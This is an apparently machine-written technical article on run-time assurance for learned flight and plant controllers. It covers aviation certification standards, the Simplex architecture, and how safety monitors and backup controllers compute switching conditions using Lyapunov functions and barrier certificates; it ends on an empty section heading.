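# Architectures for confining learned controllers within certified safety envelopes

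## Why learned controllers are confined, and what certification asks for

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Engineers generally cannot verify such software to the standard that an aircraft's flight controls must meet. When they want its performance anyway, they surround it with simpler parts that they can verify, which check it during operation and can override it. This practice is called run-time assurance.

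To hold a small unmanned aircraft at a set altitude, a controller might read height, pitch angle and airspeed from sensors fifty times a second. Each time, it computes an angle for the elevator, the hinged tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, and an actuator moves the elevator to that angle. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the loop repeats. A conventional controller is a short formula that multiplies the height error and the pitch rate by a few fixed numbers and adds the results. An engineer can explain why each number has the value it has. A neural network can replace the formula, with the same inputs and output, but it computes the angle using thousands of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has set. The network may fly the aircraft better than the formula did, especially in gusts, but no one can identify which weights keep the nose from rising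 too far at low speed, or show that any of them do.

### Why tests and proofs fall short

How much this matters depends on the harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software published by the American standards body RTCA, has five levels, known generally as criticality levels. Engineers assign them after a safety assessment of the whole aircraft, in which they work out what would happen if the software failed at a bad moment. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and the people aboard. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E is for failures that have no effect on safety. The software that moves the elevator would be level A on an airliner, but might be much lower on a light drone over empty fields.

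The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A. Most of them concern how the software was developed: written requirements, code and tests that trace back to those requirements, and, at the upper levels, an independent check of much of the work. One level A objective, which suits neural networks badly, requires tests to show that each condition in each decision in the code can by itself change the outcome of that decision. This is demanding for hand-written logic and exposes untested cases. But a neural network's code is mostly a loop of multiplications with very few decisions, so a handful of inputs exercises nearly all of it. The resulting high coverage is weak evidence that the network works correctly, because any faults are in its weights.

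A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on this mismatch since 2019. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), current standards assume that engineers start from requirements, produce a design that other people can audit, and trace the source code to functions. With machine learning, the design comes from data, people cannot directly understand it, and its low-level details do not trace to any functional need.

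For the most serious failures, flight testing alone cannot practically make up for the missing trace. Commercial aviation requires these failures to be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one event in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to collect. Simulation is faster, but it tests the network against a model of the aircraft and its weather. Retraining also puts earlier test results in question because, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out,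 the retrained model is not the one that was tested.

Formal verification of the network looks more promising, because a proof covers every input in a region at once. An engineer specifies the region and a property of the output, and a solver tries to prove that the property holds throughout. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue, without measurements, that the method scales badly to large networks and that someone has to write the property down. They are discussing foundation models, which are very large general-purpose networks, so scaling matters less for a small elevator controller, but the difficulty of specifying the property remains at any size. "The command never exceeds ten degrees" is easy to state and perhaps to prove. A proof about one pass through the network does not establish that the aircraft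 stays clear of the ground, because that depends on the airframe, the wind and many passes round the control loop. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge the work on provably safe neural controllers but still conclude that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees, so an applicant for level A cannot count on obtaining one.

### Envelope, monitor, backup and partition

Run-time assurance requires the physical system to stay within a known set of acceptable states, called the safety envelope, but doesn't require proof that the network is right. For the altitude example, the envelope might consist of every state in which the aircraft is at least 50 metres above the terrain and its pitch angle is within 20 degrees of level. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function φᵢ of the state *x* that must not go negative, so the envelope is the set A = {*x* : φᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for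 every *i*}. In one of their examples, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, so the single function is the distance between the two in metres, minus 30.

A system can be inside the envelope and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. They therefore define a smaller safe set S inside A, such that if *x*(t₀) is in S, a given controller keeps *x*(t) in S at all later times. When that controller is the one held in reserve, S is the recoverable set, the states from which the reserve controller can still keep the system inside the envelope.

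The recoverable set is specific to one controller and one model of the machine. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 250. If the set was computed for a dry road, its edge is 125 metres too close to a wall when the road is wet, even if the code is correct. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it, and they treat models with explicit uncertainty as one remedy.

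Two components use these sets. The backup controller, which is simpler than the learned one, takes over when the learned one is no longer trusted. The monitor decides at each step which controller's command reaches the actuators. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the learned controller supplies a desired input, and the assurance mechanism maps that input and the current state to an actual input, prioritizing safety first and closeness to the desired input second. Most of the time, the desired and actual inputs are identical. The Simplex architecture is the classic arrangement of a learned or otherwise unverified controller, a backup and a monitor, and its central design question is when the monitor should switch.

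A monitor and a backup protect against one kind of failure, a wrong command. If the network commands "nose down 15 degrees" close to the ground, the monitor detects the danger and the backup pulls up. But the network is also a program on a computer, and it can do harm even when its output is correct. The command may be late. A network that usually takes 5 milliseconds and once takes 60 misses two cycles of a loop that runs every 20, and the elevator meanwhile stays where the last command put it. Worse, a slow network may occupy the processor and keep the monitor from running. The network's software may also corrupt other software. A write to the wrong region of memory can change the monitor's limits or the backup's code, so that they may no longer protect against a wrong command.

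Engineers use partitions to address these last two failures. A partition is a share of the computer's memory, devices and processor time that belongs to one application or virtual machine. Spatial isolation addresses corruption by guaranteeing that software in one partition cannot read or change the memory or devices of another without permission. Temporal isolation guarantees that one partition cannot delay another beyond a stated bound, which keeps the monitor and backup on schedule. It does not guarantee that the network produces its output on time, so the monitor still needs a deadline after which it hands control to the backup. The partitions are enforced by a kernel or by a hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems side by side on one machine.

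A correct monitor is useless unless partitioning prevents the network from overwriting it or starving it of processor time. Partitioning works without a monitor, but it does not check whether commands are safe, so even perfect partitions will deliver a disastrous elevator command to the actuator on time.

### The certification bargain

Run-time assurance reduces the evidence a developer must provide about the neural network for certification, in return for strong evidence about the monitor, the backup controller and whatever separates them from the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that the learned component may still contain surprises, but the architecture ensures that they have no impact on safety.

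The exchange is attractive because the confining parts have a narrower job. Hobbs and colleagues note that whoever verifies them can ignore what the learned controller does to improve performance, such as saving fuel or tracking a path closely. A larger network doesn't make this verification harder, and developers need not repeat it when they retrain. The mechanism also works the same way whether the primary controller is a network or a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

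A developer can build a confined network to a lower standard, but the monitor and backup that confine it must meet the level that the learned controller's job would require. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes this rule as it stood in the working group that drafted the current aviation standard. If the job is level A, the monitor and the backup must both be built to level A. The backup may fly less well than the network, but it has to be safe everywhere the network is allowed to go.

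So the argument depends on the monitor and backup being simple enough to reach level A. This is plausible for a minimum altitude requirement, since the monitor needs a height, a sink rate and a terrain map. It is much less plausible for a requirement such as "do not hit a pedestrian", because a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians probably contains a neural network, which raises the same certification problem as the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run-time assurance is a way to raise confidence in safety, not a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

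### The parts in ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 turns this bargain into requirements for aircraft. ASTM International, a standards body, first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The edition it now lists as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. A marked-up comparison of the two editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows how the definition of a "complex function" changed. In 2017 it meant software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Since 2021 it has meant the unassured function for which someone is using run-time assurance. A plain commercial autopilot with no development records now qualifies on the same terms as a neural network, because the definition depends on missing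 evidence.

| Component in F3269 | Role | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the job; for example, the learned controller | No |
| Input Manager | Takes in assured and unassured data, checks their validity and consistency, and passes assured data to the other parts | Yes |
| Safety Monitor | Continuously evaluates the behaviour of the aircraft, of the Complex Function, or of both, and selects whose output to use | Yes |
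| RTA Switch | Delivers the selected output, and only that one, to the aircraft | Yes |
| Recovery Function | Generates outputs intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

"Recovery Function" is another name for the backup controller. The Safety Monitor and the run-time assurance (RTA) Switch together perform the role called "monitor" elsewhere. The standard separates deciding from switching, although an implementer may distribute the functions over hardware and software as convenient.

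Two limits govern the behaviour of these parts. The "predefined bounds" are the safety envelope, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. So if the network flies the aircraft into the ground, the fault under the standard lies with the parts that should have prevented it. The monitor acts on a second limit, the trigger threshold, which the designer derives from the bounds to leave time for recovery. The 2017 edition divided that time into reading the sensors, deciding and switching, starting the recovery, and performing the manoeuvre. If the first three steps take half a second, an aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second loses 25 metres before the manoeuvre begins. An appendix to the 2021 edition gives a worked timing requirement.

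Nagarajan and colleagues explain how a designer decides where the network may operate. The designer describes the network's intended range in suitable dimensions, such as speed or sensor range, and checks that at every operating point some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer builds one or forbids the network to operate at that point. The evidence for the monitors and recovery functions therefore determines the network's permitted range, and good performance outside their coverage does not extend it.

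ASTM allows the recovery function to be a human instead of software, and two of the examples that Nagarajan and colleagues describe rely on one. In the first, a run-time assurance system surrounds a machine-learning autopilot and is backed up by a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. The second comes from two decades of flights with an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns the difference between the design model and the real dynamics, with a safety pilot as the general backup. In a third example, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center, the recovery function ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geofence. Backups therefore differ in how much protection they provide, and knowing that a learned controller "has run-time assurance" is not enough to know what happens after the switch to the backup.

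ASTM places hardware and software integration outside the scope of F3269, to be considered separately during development. The standard therefore mainly addresses wrong commands. It covers delay along the path from sensor to recovery, but an applicant has to look elsewhere for rules on whether the network and the monitor may share a processor, and on what must separate them if they do. When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote, the working group was still discussing whether the complex function's unassured output should pass through the Input Manager's checks before reaching the monitor and the switch. In the draft, that output went straight to both, and the designer was responsible for protecting the monitor from corruption by unassured data.

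### Where the regulators stand in late 2026

Confinement would matter less if a developer could certify the network itself. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing guidance for that, designated ARP6983/ED-324. According to the two organizations' August 2025 presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which the network trains on examples with known right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for functions that the safety assessment places above assurance level C. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward, is a common way to train learned pilots, but the guidance will not cover it until a second issue.

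Even this limited document is late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require as due in June 2027. The first issue would not cover a network that moves an airliner's elevator, because such a network is level A, and it would also exclude the network if it were produced by reinforcement learning. For levels A and B, some form of confinement therefore looks like the only route that an applicant could now describe to an authority in terms of a published standard.

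The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing both formal rules and non-binding guidance on AI. In November 2025 it published a proposed rule package, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA describes the package as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, meant to keep safety at its current level. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will carry the generic framework into the rules for individual aviation domains. The guidance takes the form of concept papers. In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a third issue for comment until 12 August, calling it a vector of exploration. This issue covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

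EASA's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 3, advanced automation, according to the part left to the human, and is separate from DO-178C's grading by harm. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The second point weakens the case for designs whose recovery function is a pilot. EASA also applies a limited form of the certification bargain to the software tools that aviation organisations use, though not to flight controls. A tool that people rely on unchecked needs qualification, but it may not if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

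The position of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less clear. Military & Aerospace Electronics, a trade publication, reports that the FAA, like EASA, is developing guidance that adapts established safety principles to software that learns, without replacing existing standards, but this account is second-hand and general. According to SAE Update (2024), FAA liaisons support the joint committee, and an FAA software specialist supplied the machine-learning autopilot example for F3269. Neither contribution commits the FAA to accepting a particular learned controller, confined or not.

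## The original Simplex architecture and its switching rule

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the early 1990s because factories and armed forces were keeping outdated control software in service, since a faulty replacement could halt production or cause an accident. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives an anecdotal example in which a research department raised a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant with a minor change to the processing sequence. The factory never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, the last attempt to modify them had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager refused to risk another attempt.

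The standard protection against failure was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority output. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program has a bug, because every copy has the same bug. Majority voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers install a new program on one of three computers, the other two outvote it, so even an excellent upgrade has no effect. If they install it on two, it wins every vote, and a bug in it makes the whole system fail.

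Simplex avoids the paradox by checking the physical system instead of comparing outputs. Two controllers can issue different commands and both be acceptable, provided each keeps the plant (the machine under control) within its requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive. The monitor therefore lets a new controller run while the plant stays within its limits, and returns control to a trusted one if the plant exceeds them.

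On a single computer, the trusted controller runs in a "safety unit" that carries all communication between the new software and the rest of the system. The new software has its own region of memory. To stop it from using up the processor, the designer can either count the processor cycles it consumes or give the safety unit a higher priority. To replace a controller, engineers start the new one beside the old one and feed it live data without using its output. Once the new controller has settled, they turn the old one's output off and the new one's on.

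Sha's group demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug at the application level. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. They do not say how many bugs people tried, so this demonstrates the idea more than it measures its reliability. A second prototype used three computers, one in charge and the others monitoring the plant. A majority could remove the leader within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. According to Sha and colleagues, this prototype tolerated even malicious software with full administrator rights on one machine. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the method to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, an industrial process for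 laying down thin films, in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (1998).

### Simplicity as a substitute for diversity

In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) turned the upgrade technique into a general argument about how to spend a limited development budget. Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust software. The best-known form of diversity is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system votes on the results. The main difficulty, as *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) explains, is that even a small probability of correlated faults removes much of the expected gain in reliability. The teams also have to share the budget.

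A rough calculation shows how dividing development effort can affect reliability. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, uses the standard reliability formula R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. Suppose that λ is proportional to a program's complexity divided by the effort put into it, and that one program given all the effort fails on about 10% of missions. Three equally complex programs given a third of the effort each are individually much less reliable, and their majority vote fails on about 18% of missions. If the single program fails on only 1%, the majority vote fails on about 0.26%, but a shared fault that occurs on 0.5% of missions removes most of that advantage. A program with a tenth of the complexity and half the effort fails on about 2% of missions when the full program fails on 10%. It therefore makes sense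 to put a lot of effort into a small component, provided that safety depends only on that component.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates such a design with sorting. An engineer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. A small verified component allows the fast program to rearrange items but not to add, delete or alter them, and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is always correct regardless of who or what wrote the fast program.

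Control is harder, because usually no one can check whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore rejects only commands that might take the plant outside the region where the backup can stabilise it. He cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. In Sha's view, the aircraft under its normal controller should stay within the stability envelope of the secondary one. The example supports pairing a complex controller with a simple one, but Sha does not describe a monitor that enforces this condition at every step.

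### From a Lyapunov function to an ellipsoid

To build such a monitor, a designer has to know the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues require the plant to stay safe indefinitely, because in general no one knows in advance how long the backup will need to overcome the plant's momentum. Simulating the backup from each state for a fixed time, such as ten seconds, would therefore not establish which states are recoverable, even if there were finitely many to try.

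A Lyapunov function makes the simulation unnecessary. It is a function of the state that behaves somewhat like energy. It is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the backup is in control. If the function equals 1 on the boundary of a region and is lower inside, a state that starts inside can never leave under the backup, because the function's value would have to increase.

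For a linear plant, the designer can find such a function systematically. Let the plant obey d*x*/d*t* = A*x* + B*u*, where *x* is the list of numbers that make up the state, *u* is the command, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. For a pendulum on a cart, *x* has four entries: the cart's position and speed, and the rod's angle and rate of turn. The backup computes its command as *u* = −K*x*, with fixed numbers K, so the plant under the backup obeys d*x*/d*t* = (A − BK)*x*. Now take V(*x*) = *x*ᵀP*x*, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every *x* except zero. Differentiating V along the plant's path gives

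d*V*/d*t* = *x*ᵀ[(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK)]*x*.

If P makes the right-hand side negative for every nonzero *x*, V is a Lyapunov function for the backup controller. The states with *x*ᵀP*x* < 1 form an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions), and a state that starts inside it stays inside under the backup.

The ellipsoid must also lie inside the safety envelope. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, write each limit on the state as *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ 1, where *a* is a known list of numbers. In their pendulum example, the rod's angle might have to stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical because the linear equations describe the rod poorly when it leans further. For the upper limit, *a* has 1/0.3 in the angle's position and zeros elsewhere. Inside the ellipsoid, *a*ᵀ*x* can approach but not exceed the square root of *a*ᵀP⁻¹*a*, so the ellipsoid respects the limit if *a*ᵀP⁻¹*a*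 ≤ 1. A similar test on K ensures that the backup never commands more than the actuator can deliver.

The designer then looks for the largest ellipsoid that passes all these tests. With K fixed, the conditions are linear matrix inequalities in P⁻¹, which standard software solves efficiently. Yang and colleagues identify this method as the earliest way to compute a Simplex switching condition. It applies only to linear plants with linear backup controllers.

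A backup controller cannot always recover a plant that is still inside its safety envelope. Consider a plant with a single state, d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, where *u* is between −1 and 1 and the safety envelope is |*x*| ≤ 2. Without control, *x* moves away from zero. When *x* is positive, the strongest correction is *u* = −1, which gives d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 1. This is negative as long as *x* is below 1, and the negative side is symmetric, so a backup that pushes at full strength can recover from any |*x*| < 1. At *x* = 1.5 the plant is still inside the envelope, but even at full strength the backup cannot keep *x* from reaching 2 about 0.7 seconds later.

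Suppose the designer chooses the linear backup *u* = −2*x*. It stays within the actuator's limit only while |*x*| ≤ 0.5, so the largest set the method can certify is 4*x*² < 1, or |*x*| < 0.5. If the backup instead applies the actuator's full force whenever −2*x* exceeds the limit, it recovers from twice as far out. The ellipsoid is therefore an inner estimate of the recoverable set, containing only recoverable states but not all of them. Leaving some out reduces performance, because the monitor takes control away from the learned controller sooner than necessary. A gentler backup, *u* = −1.1*x*, enlarges the certified set to |*x*| < 0.91 but returns the plant to zero ten times more slowly.

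### Why the monitor has to look ahead

A monitor that tests only whether the present state is recoverable can switch too late, because nothing restricts the learned controller between checks. For the one-state plant with a full-strength backup and a check every 0.1 seconds, *x* = 0.9 is recoverable, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in control. If that controller then applies *u* = +1, *x* is about 1.10 at the next check and the backup can no longer bring it back.

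The correct limit follows from the plant's equation. Under a constant *u* = +1, a plant that starts at *x*₀ reaches

*x*(*t*) = (*x*₀ + 1)e^*t* − 1.

To be recoverable at the next check, *x*(0.1) must be below 1, which requires *x*₀ < 2e^(−0.1) − 1, or about 0.81. The backup must therefore take over at 0.81, although it could recover from anything below 1. If, for example, a slow computer or a lagging actuator delays the switch by another 0.1 seconds, the harmful command can last for 0.2 seconds and the limit falls to 2e^(−0.2) − 1, about 0.64. Even with a perfect monitor and backup, the limit would be 0.21 if the command could last for 0.5 seconds, and at 0.7 seconds there would be no state from which the learned controller could safely start.

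These limits assume the worst possible command. A monitor that can read the actual command before it reaches the actuator can be more permissive. For example, at *x* = 0.9, a learned controller that commands −1 brings the plant back to about 0.89 by the next check, so there is no reason to switch away from it. If the command is *u* = 0, the limit is 0.90 instead of 0.81.

Yang and colleagues state the general rule as two tests. The learned controller keeps control only if it cannot reach an unsafe state at any time in the coming period, and if every state it could reach at the end of the period is recoverable. The second test alone is insufficient because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers two metres in 0.1 seconds, so it could be on one side of a power line at one check and on the other at the next, with both positions recoverable.

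A short induction proves that this rule works. The plant starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor uses the prediction to decide whether the learned controller may continue. If both tests pass, the plant stays safe until the next check and is again in a recoverable state at that point. If either test fails, the backup takes over immediately. This switch is safe because the previous check established that the present state is recoverable.

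### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, which may be faulty or hostile, but it depends on assumptions about everything else. The table covers the main ones for the one-state plant, with a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds and switches at 0.81.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model is correct | The true plant is d*x*/d*t* = 1.25*x* + *u* | The backup recovers only from \|*x*\| < 0.8, so a switch at 0.81 is already too late |
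| Disturbances stay within the bound | A steady outside push of 0.2, where the designer allowed for none | The recoverable set shrinks to \|*x*\| < 0.8, and the monitor should switch at 0.61 |
| Sensing is correct | The sensor reads 0.05 too low | A true state of 0.85 reads as 0.80, the monitor does nothing, and *x* can pass 1 before the next check |
| Actuators deliver the command | The actuator has lost a fifth of its strength | The backup again recovers only from \|*x*\| < 0.8 |
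| The switch acts on time | The monitor misses one check | From 0.80, *x* can reach 1.2 before the backup acts |
| The plant starts in a recoverable state | An operator starts the system at *x* = 1.1 | The monitor switches at once, but the backup cannot recover |
| The monitor and backup run correctly | The computer crashes | No switch takes place |

A designer can allow for some of these failures in advance. If disturbances can reach 0.2, setting the limit at 0.61 restores the guarantee, and an uncertain sensor or a slow switch requires a similar margin. But each margin reduces the learned controller's operating range, and the guarantee holds only while disturbances, sensor errors and switching delays stay within the margins. A gust twice as strong as the design allows can carry the plant out of the recoverable set even if every component works as specified.

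Physical damage is a particular problem because it changes the plant while the monitor keeps using the old model. In Wang and colleagues' example, damage to the wheels of the pendulum's cart increases friction and changes how the cart and rod respond to a given force. An ellipsoid computed for the undamaged cart may then contain states from which the backup can no longer recover. Their design, RSimplex, adds a component that estimates how far the plant's actual behaviour differs from the model. RSimplex switches to a backup built to tolerate such changes when the state is about to leave the safe region or the estimate exceeds a threshold.

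This only relaxes the first assumption in the table. Wang and colleagues still need known bounds on the size of the change in the dynamics and a minimum time between failures, and they assume that no sensor or actuator fails. Some designers drop a further assumption, that the backup itself is correct, as in the work on simulated F-16s in the next section, where neither controller has a proof of correctness.

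### System-Level Simplex

The last row of the table lists a weakness of the single-computer design. The operating system enforces both the new software's separate memory and the safety unit's priority on the processor. If the operating system crashes, the monitor and the backup stop along with the software they guard against, and the actuator may hold its last command. In the one-state plant, holding a command of +1 from *x* = 0.5 makes the state unrecoverable in less than 0.3 seconds.

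In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) set out to close this gap. They point out that application-level methods, even formally verified ones, leave a system exposed to errors in the real-time operating system, the middleware (the software layer between operating system and application) and the microprocessor.

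Their System-Level Simplex, an approach that co-author Sha had described a year earlier, therefore moves the monitor and the backup onto separate hardware. The backup becomes a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. A tool generates the circuit description directly from a verified design. The circuit needs no operating system, so an operating-system fault cannot disable it. The complex controller stays on an ordinary processor with ordinary software, and the circuit takes over if either crashes. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* calls this fail-operational behaviour through degradation, meaning that the system keeps working after a fault but performs less well.

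The three-computer prototype of 1995 could already survive the loss of a whole computer, so the main advantage of System-Level Simplex is lower cost. The backup is simple enough to fit in a small circuit, and the designer does not need to install three copies of the expensive part. The processor and the circuit can still fail together if they read the same faulty sensor or share a failed power supply, and a circuit that correctly implements the wrong plant model is no safer than a program that does. Separate hardware also adds cost and weight, and some recent designs do without it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), for example, places the learning components and the safety functions on one chip, with a hypervisor between them.

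### How designers now compute the switching condition

Most plants that need a safety envelope are nonlinear, so the ellipsoid method either does not apply or covers only a small region around one operating point. One alternative is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the plant could reach within a given time. It works for nonlinear plants and for hybrid systems, which switch between modes with different dynamics, as a car does when it changes gear.

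Yang and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this generality. Programs of this kind typically divide the state space into regions, and the number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of states. At ten divisions per state, the four-state pendulum has 10,000 regions, and an aircraft model with twelve states has a trillion. The computed set is also larger than the true one, and the excess tends to grow with the length of the prediction. This is a serious problem for the recoverable set, whose definition has no time limit, because the estimate may spread until it overlaps unsafe states that the plant would never reach. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* states that the monitor must never let the system enter an unsafe state, but should use the complex controller as much as possible.

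Yang and colleagues find the recoverable set beforehand with a barrier certificate and use reachability only for the short step to the next check, where the excess is small. The certificate is a function *h* of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and, once positive, never falls below zero under the backup. Formally, d*h*/d*t* ≥ −σ(*h*) under the backup, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. So *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

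This requirement is weaker than the one for a Lyapunov function, because the plant does not have to settle anywhere. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a water tank whose controller keeps the level moving up and down within a range. The level has no resting point, so a Lyapunov argument would fail, but a barrier certificate can still separate safe levels from unsafe ones. The software that searches for these certificates sometimes returns a wrong one because of numerical error, so Yang and colleagues check each result with a separate program, the solver Z3, which looks for a state that violates the conditions.

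In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) also derive the switching condition from the certificate, so the monitor does not need reachability analysis during operation. They first called the design BC-Simplex and later Bb-Simplex. The monitor uses the present state and the proposed command to predict *h* at the next check with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value of *h* and its rates of change. It then subtracts an upper bound on the prediction error, computed over all admissible states. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. The backup also takes over if the state could leave the admissible range before the next check, because the error bound would then no longer hold.

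For the one-state plant, *h* = 1 − *x*² is a barrier under the full-strength backup. The admissible range is |*x*| ≤ 1, and the learned command is +1. At *x* = 0.8, *h* is 0.36 and falling at 2.88 per second, so the first-order prediction after 0.1 seconds is 0.072. Subtracting the error bound of 0.06 leaves 0.012, so the first test passes. But *x* can rise by as much as 0.2 in one period, so the second test triggers the switch at 0.80. This is about 0.01 below the exact limit of 0.81, and the monitor's calculation takes a few multiplications.

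In their 2022 proof, Damare and colleagues treat the value predicted for the end of the period, minus the error bound, as a lower bound on *h* throughout the period. This is sound for a first-order expansion, which is a straight line starting from a positive value. A higher-order prediction can fall below zero and recover before the period ends, as in the power-line problem, so it is safer to check the predicted minimum over the period as well.

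Damare and colleagues test the method on a microgrid, a local electricity network with its own sources, such as solar panels and batteries, that can run with or without the main grid. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning regulates the voltage at a solar installation's inverter. The backup is a droop controller, a traditional design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the mismatch in power. They simulated the microgrid, with up to three energy sources, in RTDS, an industry-standard real-time power simulator. They report that the method derived switching conditions automatically, that the conditions were not overly conservative, and that the system remained safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller. Safety under attack is expected from the theorem, since its proof covers every command the neural controller could issue. The finding on conservatism is more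 informative, because no theorem guarantees that a safe switching condition will let the neural controller operate much of the time. Both results depend on the simulated microgrid behaving like the model used for the certificate.

For linear systems, recent work has returned to the ellipsoid and asks more of the backup. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backups do not set a deadline for recovery or try to maximise the region in which the backup is safe. A slow backup may keep the plant inside its envelope but leave it near the edge for a long time, as *u* = −1.1*x* did above. They therefore require V = *x*ᵀP*x* to shrink by at least a fixed fraction α at every control step:

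(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) < (1 − α)P,

where A and B now describe the change over one step. If V has to fall to a tenth of its starting value within 20 steps, α must be about 0.11. Given the deadline, their method searches for the backup with the largest region inside the safety limits that the state never leaves.

Adhikary and Dey also account for processor time by designing several backups that run at different rates, so that the system can use a slower one, which uses less processor time, when the state allows it. Switching between controllers that are each stable can cause instability, so the method permits only combinations that preserve the required rate of recovery. They evaluate the backups and the policy for choosing among them on several benchmark control systems with limited processor time. The guarantee applies to a model linearised around one operating point, with unbounded random noise,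 so a designer using it for certification would still have to establish how far from that point the model holds and how large a disturbance the backup must withstand.

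## Neural networks avoiding collisions between simulated F-16s

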